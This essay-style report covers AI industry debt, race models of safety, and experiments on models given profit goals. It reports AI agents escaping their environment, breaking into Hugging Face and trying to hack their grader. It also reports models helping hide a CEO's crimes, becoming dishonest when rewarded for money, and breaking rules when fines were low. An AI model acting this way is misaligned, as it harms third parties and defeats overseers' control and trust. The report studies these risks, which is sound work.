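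Government policy also matters. When Jackson and Victor cut consumer spending in their model by 5% for two years, output fluctuates and then settles. If the government responds by trying to balance its budget regardless of the effects, the economy collapses.

### Which imperatives hold up

Richters and Siemoneit sort the proposed imperatives into five groups and accept two: competition through new technology, and states' need for high employment. They reject the other three: the monetary system, the pursuit of profit under ordinary competition, and people's striving for more. In a later version, *Growth imperatives* (2019), they say that technology traps households as well as companies in a race to become more efficient. For instance, a worker may need a car or a smartphone because employers now expect everyone to have one.

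Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of growth, denied that capitalism has to grow. He told Harper's Magazine in 2008 that nothing intrinsic in the system means "it cannot exist happily in a stationary state". His view is compatible with most of what Richters and Siemoneit say, since they also think a market economy could be stationary, perhaps if governments limited resource extraction. Problems arise when companies keep finding cheaper ways to replace labour. AI could do this on a very large scale, so it may strengthen both of the growth imperatives that Richters and Siemoneit accept.

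### Debt and expectations in the AI industry

The largest borrowers in the AI boom are the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run huge cloud data centres. The Bank of England, which published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) in November, expects these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank said that AI investment is supporting the world economy, but warned that the scale and breadth of its financing make the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

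Bonds are only part of what these companies have promised to pay. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) puts their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, counting leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as existing debt. The companies will owe some of this only if things go wrong, so the total is not a forecast of spending.

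A rough calculation shows how much revenue such borrowing requires. Suppose a company borrows the full $10 billion cost of a data centre at 6% interest. It spends $6 billion on chips and servers that last five years and $4 billion on buildings, power and cooling that last twenty. Each item loses value evenly over its life.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of chips and servers | $6 billion ÷ 5 | $1.2 billion |
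| Depreciation of buildings, power and cooling | $4 billion ÷ 20 | $0.2 billion |
| Interest | 6% of $10 billion | $0.6 billion |
| **Total** | | **$2.0 billion** |

The data centre has to bring in $2 billion a year before its owner pays for electricity, staff or taxes, or makes any profit. The life of the chips affects this figure more than the interest rate does. If the chips last only three years, the figure would rise to $2.8 billion, while interest at 8% would raise it to just $2.2 billion.

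None of this requires revenue to grow. An owner who earned $2 billion every year, after running costs, could replace the equipment as it wore out and go on indefinitely. But suppose better chips allow rivals to cut the price of computing by 20% a year. The owner would then have to sell 25% more computing each year to earn the same amount. If the data centre is already full, the owner cannot do this without new equipment, and so may have to expand computing even if revenue stays flat.

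Repeated borrowing does require growing revenue. On the same assumptions, data centres worth $305 billion need about $61 billion a year to cover interest and depreciation. If the hyperscalers borrow and spend as much again the following year, the figure rises to about $122 billion. For comparison, Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of $100 billion in July. (Hyperscalers have many other customers, so the two companies do not have to cover these costs alone.)

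Investors expect Anthropic to become much larger. It began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026, in an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record. By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is more than seventeen times the July revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI together. If investors wanted a 10% return and expected no growth, Anthropic would have to pay them $175 billion a year to justify this price.

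### How far AI developers have a choice

The hyperscalers have the most freedom. They have large businesses besides AI, and the interest on $305 billion of debt at 6% is about $18 billion a year. They could probably stop adding to their debt without going bankrupt, although some of their data centres might lose money and their share prices would probably fall. Fear of losing the market to a rival gives them a strong reason to build, but building is a bet about the future, and they decide how much to borrow for it.

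Companies that mainly develop AI are under more pressure, because a model that falls behind may not earn back what it cost. But the pressure still depends on the company's goals. When OpenAI's chief scientist defended work on self-improving AI as the only way to stay at the frontier, he assumed that OpenAI had to stay there. A developer could sell cheaper, narrower systems instead. It would probably have to shrink, and it might not survive if it had already committed to buying computing power for years ahead.

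The way a company raises money also affects its freedom to slow down. Anthropic owes no interest on new shares, so it can disappoint its shareholders without defaulting, and those shareholders have almost no control over the company. A loan of the same size would leave it much less room to slow down. However, a low share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money and to keep staff who own shares.

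AI developers therefore expand largely by choice at first, but are increasingly forced to continue. Each loan or long contract that relies on future growth makes stopping more expensive. If pension funds and banks come to depend on AI companies' debts and share prices, governments may also feel that they have to keep the boom going, much as they have rescued banks that were too big to fail.

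## How competition between AI developers affects safety

Safety work takes time, so a developer that loses money when it falls behind has a reason to do less of it. But a disaster would hurt the developer too, which gives it a reason to be careful. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of this choice, most of which describe a race.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

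c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk because those teams never finish.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

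Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. Without a rival, A would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing from haste. With B in the race, A has to stop B from overtaking it by taking fewer precautions:

1. Say A chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.
2. B can beat this with a safety level just under 0.3.
3. B would then have almost a 30% chance of success. If it let A win, it would get nothing even if A's AI worked, so B takes the risk.
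4. A expects this and lowers its own safety. It is out of B's reach only at 0.3, where its score is 0.5 and B could match it only by taking no precautions at all.

A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%. B never builds anything, but its presence has raised the risk from zero to 70%.

If e is 0.5, B has less reason to gamble. When A's safety level is 0.6, letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, which is as much as B could get by overtaking. A can therefore stay at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, if Δ is the gap in capability between the two leading teams, the winner's safety level is

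s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3, the race becomes completely safe once e falls to 0.3. With a gap of 0.1 and an e of 1, it ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1. Only the comparisons between the percentages matter, because the percentages are not forecasts.

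| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, partly because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone. Less enmity between teams makes it safer. The race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to cut corners. But learning about rivals can also give a team that finds it is far ahead less reason to cut corners, which is why the last column is lower than the one before it when enmity is 0.5.

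Extra teams raise the risk, with one exception. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, they can lower it, because only weak teams then skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model includes neither growth nor profit. Growth could raise e, since a developer that has borrowed against future sales has more to lose from coming second than one with a steady business, but so could scientific prestige or a military threat. The teams cut safety even though they would suffer the disaster themselves. The race can therefore cause harm even without the externality in the release example, where most of the damage fell on other people.

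The effect of competition on safety depends largely on whether safety work slows development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same model to companies, assumes that it does because higher technical standards are costly to implement. That seems right for three more months of testing, but less clearly so for safety research. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, the blog post that Couldry criticised, notes that OpenAI's progress on alignment has mostly been intertwined with general progress. For instance, training models on human feedback was an alignment technique and was also key to the first AI assistants. Companies in a race would willingly fund safety work of this kind.

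### Later models

In the two-team example the leader always wins, so only the leader can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) focuses more on the laggard. It models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is more capable, it may deploy while still behind. A large lead makes the race safe in the 2013 model, but it may not if a desperate rival can still deploy a dangerous technology.

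In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. The size of the effect may be very different in real firms, where safety staff, lawyers and regulators can object to a decision.

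Later work also complicates the finding that ignorance is safest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance and a disaster could hit both. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This makes sense if each company holds back only while it can see the other doing the same. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so there is no such restraint for secrecy to undermine.

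People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing increases several risks to the racer, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose, for illustration, that two careful developers get 3 each, two racing developers get 2 each, and one that races alone gets 4 while its careful rival gets 1. Racing is then always the better choice for each developer. But if the danger lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a developer does better by being careful when it expects its rival to be careful. It would race only if it expected its rival to race, so the two mainly need a way to trust each other.

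Whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think AI is, and they disagree about that. A developer that thinks the danger is small will see a reason to race, and its rivals will have to respond, so one such company could lead several more worried ones to speed up.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the pressure to race into three parts. Discounting is the preference for money now over the same money later. The externality of a shared hazard is that a company has little reason to count the harm a disaster would do to the public. The contest is the advantage of arriving first. A monopoly would face no contest, but the other two pressures would remain. Each part has a different remedy, and slower economic growth is not an obvious remedy for any of them.

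### Commercial reasons to be careful

Competition can also make products safer. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will pay more for one that does not delete records, and it can change supplier after a bad failure. Amodei hopes to turn this into a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete partly on safety. He describes Anthropic's strategy as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

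*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a penalty for carelessness in its model of a race. Two companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and a company that skips safety precautions works faster. If someone discovers this, a careful rival takes the whole market.

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 million in each round, precautions cost $10 million, and skipping them makes a company 1.5 times as fast. If both companies take precautions, each gets half the market and has $40 million left after paying for them. If only one skips them, it gets 60% of the market, or $60 million, but nothing if it is caught. Skipping precautions is then more profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. A large prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

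The commercial mechanism therefore works only if somebody notices the carelessness and the company suffers enough as a result. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a similar race in which the careless developer alone bears the risk, although it acknowledges that others may suffer as well. This assumption is fairly accurate for a faulty chatbot that loses its customers, but not for a catastrophe.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company can lose no more than it is worth. Courts cannot collect money it does not have, and its shareholders do not have to pay the rest. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is fully liable for any accident, and a $20 billion precaution would lower the chance of one by one percentage point. The precaution would reduce the company's expected losses by at most $10 billion, so the company would lose money by taking it,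 even if the accident would do far more than $1 trillion in damage.

| Damage from the accident | The company's loss | Value of the precaution to the company | Value of the precaution to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $500 billion |

For the two smaller accidents, the precaution costs more than it is worth to either the company or society. For the largest one, the precaution is worth its $20 billion cost to society, but the company would gain only $10 billion from it. Liability gives the company a good incentive to prevent damage up to the company's own value, but no further incentive to prevent damage beyond that.

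Investors' hopes of growth raise a developer's value and so give it more to lose. The shareholders of a developer close to bankruptcy, by contrast, have almost nothing left to lose and would gain a great deal if a gamble paid off.

Even with the cap, developers have some reason for caution, because their managers, staff and shareholders would die in a human extinction, and some of them clearly think about this. But the race model already includes this motive, since a disaster leaves every team with nothing, and it still predicts that the teams will cut safety.

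Markets could also indirectly prevent a catastrophe if the faults that would cause it also annoy customers. For example, an agent that ignores small instructions may also ignore important ones, and fixing the first problem might fix the second. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes to Amodei an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, on which AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs, and complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the theory is right, ordinary commercial discipline should help a lot. It would help much less if a dangerous system could behave well until it had a chance to do serious harm, because customers would have nothing to complain about before then.

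Customers may want a model to be persistent, although this trait is dangerous. A buyer who sees only the finished task will probably prefer a model as persistent as GPT-6.1 Astra, even if it sometimes takes actions it wasn't authorized to take.

### OpenAI's delays

Events at OpenAI in 2026 are some evidence for both sides. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei's essay describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded them.

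OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI said it held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for longer and restarted a big one on August 28. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the pause covered the largest such run the company had planned.

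On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning.

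OpenAI had delayed a model for safety before. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model whose files anyone would be able to download, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported. Concern for reputation should be strongest for releases like this, because the company cannot quietly fix a mistake and it would stay visible for years.

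OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests in late September. The model was finished, and the company had close rivals and was expected to go public, so waiting was probably expensive.

However, the delays were short. OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model in November, and Anthropic postponed its next training run for at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. We can't tell from the length of the pauses whether the companies stopped for as long as the problems required or only for as long as competition allowed.

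### Changes to safety frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability requires. The companies write these rules themselves and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. The clause is still the clearest sign of competition in a company's own rules, because it makes one developer's safeguards depend on another's actions.

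The changes in 2026 mostly went in the opposite direction. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said its internal practices went beyond the law in some places. In August the company began to rewrite its safety rules and tightened its research systems. According to OpenAI's safety overview, it also introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

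A law that binds every developer removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since rivals have to slow down as well. An incident encourages care in a different way, by exposing a hidden fault and threatening the company's reputation. Both happened in 2026, when models also became much more capable, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and that they were "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). More than 100 million people saw his posts within a day.

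Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such warnings are advertising, and that insiders who talk about extinction are telling investors how important their work is. This could explain some statements by executives, but it fits Coxon's case poorly. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, so he probably gave up a lot of money.

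The reactions of staff who stay at a company are more informative than those of people who resign in protest, because employees who think things are going well rarely make the news. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger had no obvious commercial reason to say this just before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

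David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, left the company in late September after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken and that its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants require. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

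Robinson objected above all to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding the problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Trial and error works well as long as people can recover from each error. It also suits a company in a hurry, because users find faults that the company would take much longer to find alone. But many software firms with no serious rival also work this way, so AI developers might continue to do so even without competition.

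### The essays on pacing

Pachocki and Amodei both published essays in September 2026 calling for slower AI development, though they still lead the work that worries them. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until everyone had to meet shared safety standards.

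At the same time, OpenAI was speeding up. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company had announced its AI agents now did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, though he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness. If every developer accepts the argument, each one's progress becomes a reason for the others to hurry. This could happen even if none of them cared about profit.

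Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down AI development. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have helped little. By 2026, he thought, there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices, whatever its rivals did. The larger steps depend on other companies and on governments.

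Both essays fit the race model, in which a worried leader would like to be more careful but cannot be while a rival is close. They also fit a less flattering explanation, that companies ask for joint limits because asking requires no sacrifice and makes them look responsible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) appeared six days after OpenAI released its most capable model. The shelved model, the postponed training run and, if it works as Amodei promises, the access for outsiders are better evidence of sincerity than the essays because they require some sacrifice.

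### Comparing developers

None of these cases has a comparison group, so we cannot see, for example, what OpenAI would have done with GPT-6.1 Astra if it had no rivals or if its investors had expected less growth. The public also hears mainly about delays that companies choose to announce. If a company cut its tests short and nothing went wrong, few people outside the company would know.

A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. One costly delay shows that delay is possible despite competition, and one break-in shows that commercial caution does not prevent every serious failure. The statements of Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei are good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure from rivals, but much weaker evidence of how many tests that pressure prevents.

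The closest available comparison is from August 2026, when Anthropic said its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Days later, OpenAI paused some of its work, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Competition alone does not explain the difference, because the two companies sold similar products in the same market and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. However, OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, while Anthropic's incidents were less severe, according to its CEO, Dario Amodei. A month later, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down.

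A better test of whether competition shortens safety testing would be to record the number of days between the end of training and the launch for every major release over several years, and check whether that interval shrinks when a rival is about to launch. To learn how dependence on growth affects the interval, researchers would also have to compare developers that face the same rivals but depend on growth to different degrees, such as a large cloud company with other profitable businesses and a start-up that needs new investment every year. Companies do not publish the dates consistently enough for this. A shorter interval would also be hard to interpret, because it might only mean that more of the testing has been automated.

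## What happens when AI systems are told or trained to make money

Several research groups have run the same commercial AI system with different goals to see how its behavior changes. Researchers can't do the same with a company, for example by running OpenAI with and without impatient investors.

People can give an AI system the goal of making money by training it or by instructing it. Training changes the model itself, so the effect remains wherever people use the model. An instruction, such as a line telling a company's AI assistant to maximise profit, affects only that assistant and lasts only until someone deletes it. Training takes skill and money, but any business that uses an AI assistant can write an instruction.

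### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for approval. Each has about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

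The training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played twenty different people, who each commented on the messages and picked one.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of them preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the comments.

The models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in about a thousand messages per task. In one typical fault, a model pitching a watch case did not mention the material before training, but after training on comments it said the case was silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

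After training on comments, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a relative increase of 189%. In a set of 1,024 posts, that is an increase from about 17 to about 49. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular. Qwen produced less disinformation after training than Llama did before or after, so the choice of model mattered at least as much here as the training.

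The abstract of the paper gives a neater picture than its tables. It pairs each gain in success with an increase in harm, but for sales and elections the two figures come from different training runs:

| Task | Success in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm in the run that had this success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more misrepresentation | 5.7% more |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | 26.2% more disinformation, 8.5% more populism |
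| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement | The same |

In the election figures, the success result comes from Llama and the harm result from Qwen. The "6.3%" for sales means that the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of comparisons, where an even match would give 50%, not that sales rose by 6.3%.

Most of the harms still went up, but success and harm were less closely linked than the title suggests. In the sales run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose only from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches, or about one more pitch in a thousand. In another run, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often and gained almost no sales from it. (This was an increase from about nine pitches to fifteen, so chance could explain a good part of it.)

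El and Zou repeated their experiments with a simulated audience described by age, education and income instead of life stories. The trained models were at least as successful on average. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results for misrepresentation and populism are therefore the most reliable, though people may disagree about whether populist language is harmful.

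Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But they only read the descriptions. A customer who received a watch case made of the wrong material could return it and write a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

This training included no mention of profit or growth. It resembles market selection, and it had similar effects when the aim was to win votes or attention, which political parties and public broadcasters also compete for.

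### Training models on financial gain

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) rewarded a model directly for making money. Two copies of Qwen3-8B haggled as buyer and seller. If the seller of a bag of rice will accept no less than $1 and the buyer will pay no more than $2, a deal creates $1 of gains for them to share. In each round, both models named a price and sent a message. They had a deal once the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, at a price halfway between the two. The trained model's reward was its share of the gains, or nothing if there was no deal.

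In terms of the rice example, training the seller raised the price by 35 to 47 cents, depending on the training method, and training the buyer lowered it by about 45 cents. Both also became less honest. On a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest), the seller's honesty fell by up to 0.72 and the buyer's by 0.35. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have been better off not buying.

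When the researchers trained both sides together, each side's pursuit of its own profit led the two to close fewer deals and reduced their total gains from trade by up to 14 cents of each dollar available. This did not harm any third party.

Some of this dishonesty is ordinary haggling, since people also hide the most they would pay. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, with no special training, scored only a little above 1 when they knew something the other side didn't, so their claims were usually misleading but technically true. The new finding is that rewarding a model for making money made it less honest, even though the reward didn't depend on honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model, so we don't know whether larger ones would change as much.

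### Telling models to maximise profit

Businesses are more likely to instruct models than to train them. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models as financial assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document containing a possible warning sign and a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was below the threshold for telling the board.

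The models were tested with three versions of the instructions. In the first, they were given no goal. In the second, they were told that their main objective was to maximise profitability, and that they should neither raise false alarms nor miss serious risks. The third version spelled out the costs of both mistakes. Each of the eight models was run fifty times on every combination of three documents and three versions, for a total of 3,600 trials.

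The profit instruction made models accept the reassuring explanation 6.8 percentage points more often. The share that advised alerting the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The second result is probably more important, because the board can't act on a problem it doesn't know about. The models also rated the same facts as less severe.

Almost all of them mentioned the risk in their written reasoning, with or without the profit goal. What changed was how they used financial arguments. Without the goal, 56% argued that caution made financial sense, for instance because a lawsuit costs more than an investigation, and 24% used money as a reason to dismiss the risk. With the goal, the figures were 46% and 36%. Even then, profit was more often an argument for caution than against it. (Written reasoning is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer.)

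Because So deliberately chose borderline cases, on which a sensible human reviewer could have gone either way, the shift does not prove that the models made more mistakes. On clear dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model raised the alarm regardless of its instructions. The average also combines very different results. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, but the models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba barely shifted. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it had more time to reason.

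For the argument about growth, a further experiment with four models matters most. It compared eight goals with no stated goal, and left out the warning about false alarms:

| Goal | Change in risk-dismissing judgments |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 points |
| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 points |
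| Profit and safety | +6.4 points |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

Growth ranks highest, but each figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the experiment cannot distinguish growth from efficiency, profit or sound judgment. Telling a model to use sound business judgment is about as mild as a business instruction can be, and a cooperative or a public utility might well do so. If these results hold up, replacing "maximise growth" with a milder goal would not help much.

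So argues that the models were not simply following instructions, because if they had been, an equally forceful safety goal should have made them more cautious, and it didn't. But the safety goal may have added nothing new, since the company policies given to every model already included an instruction to alert the board to worrying safety trends.

### Orders to protect the company

*The Profit Alignment Problem* leaves open what models do when the wrongdoing is obvious. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told sixteen models that their primary goal was to keep an invented company profitable, then showed them signs that its chief executive had committed serious crimes. The models helped to hide the evidence in about two thirds of 160 runs, though four of the sixteen never did.

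The models were told to obey the chief executive, who asked for their help, as well as to pursue profit. The experiment had no version without the profit goal, so the behavior may reflect obedience alone, which would have produced the same result in a government ministry. The experiment also used only one scenario, with ten runs for each model.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied in all ten runs, but its later model, GPT-5.2, refused in all ten and tried to get help for the victim. OpenAI built both in the same economy and under much the same pressure to grow, so a commercial developer can evidently produce a model that puts a person's safety above a company's profit.

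### Threats, fines and deadlines

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the difference between wanting to grow and having to grow to survive. Ten models played investors who chose memes (humorous images) to post on simulated social media, and earned points called karma when a post was popular. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked disabled people or spread false claims. In the high-pressure version, a model would be removed from the game if it failed to increase its karma from 15,000 to 50,000.

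All ten models picked harmful memes more often under this pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. They also acknowledged the harm less often. When shown 92 harmful memes on their own, models called 88% of them harmful, but under pressure in the market they did so for only 53%. The "harmful" category was broad, though, and the researchers judged 228 picks in a sample of 380 to be merely edgy.

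The high-pressure version combined a higher target, a threat and some aggressive language, so Sakib and colleagues tested these separately on three of the models:

- Telling models to maximise karma as the only measure of success did not increase harmful picks. They fell by 2 points, well within the range of chance.
- Raising the target without a threat made no clear difference either.
- Adding the rule that models would be eliminated if they missed the target increased harmful picks by 9.2 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 17.

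This is the closest these experiments come to a growth imperative, and the threat had an effect while the wish for more had no visible one. That fits the view that an economy is more dangerous when companies must grow or fail than when they merely want to grow. But the evidence is thin. An earlier comparison of the same three models put the effect of adding the threat at about 20 points, so its size is very uncertain. The result is also hard to reconcile with So's, where a goal alone was enough to change judgments. Perhaps a goal can change a borderline decision, but it takes stronger pressure to get a model to post something it identifies as harmful. A public agency that faced closure for missing a target would also be under this kind of threat.

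Sakib and colleagues also report that ethical agents earned more. In a tournament between all ten models, the top three picked harmful memes less than a quarter of the time, and the bottom two picked them about nine times out of ten. This is partly because of how the researchers set up the game. Moderators removed 30% of harmful posts and imposed a penalty, so the best harmful meme earned about half as much on average as the best funny one.

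When models played alone, the advantage was much less clear. The paper gives a correlation of 0.37 between ethical choices and returns, but the correlation calculated from the returns it lists for each model is only about 0.05. For example, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose harmful memes 90% of the time under pressure and had one of the highest returns.

The models kept choosing harmful memes even though it was a bad bet, and raising the removal rate to 50% did not stop them. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found that penalties can even backfire. They told twelve models to buy printer toner for a company at low cost. An environmental regulation required the supplier to have a certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800.

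When the prompt included a legal requirement to use a certified supplier but no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding a fine of $2,400 and a low chance of an audit reduced compliance in seven of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely.

The model may have begun to treat the fine as a price. If the chance of an audit is one in ten, a $2,400 fine costs $240 on average, and breaking the rule saves $2,400. A fine or tax on an externality that is set too low may therefore work worse than a plain rule. Models also did badly when a board policy put cost first, and compliance fell to 4% or less in five of them.

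Across the main set of tests, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. These figures make the models look more prone to breaking rules than they were, because in a third of the conditions the prompt said that the rule was not mandatory.

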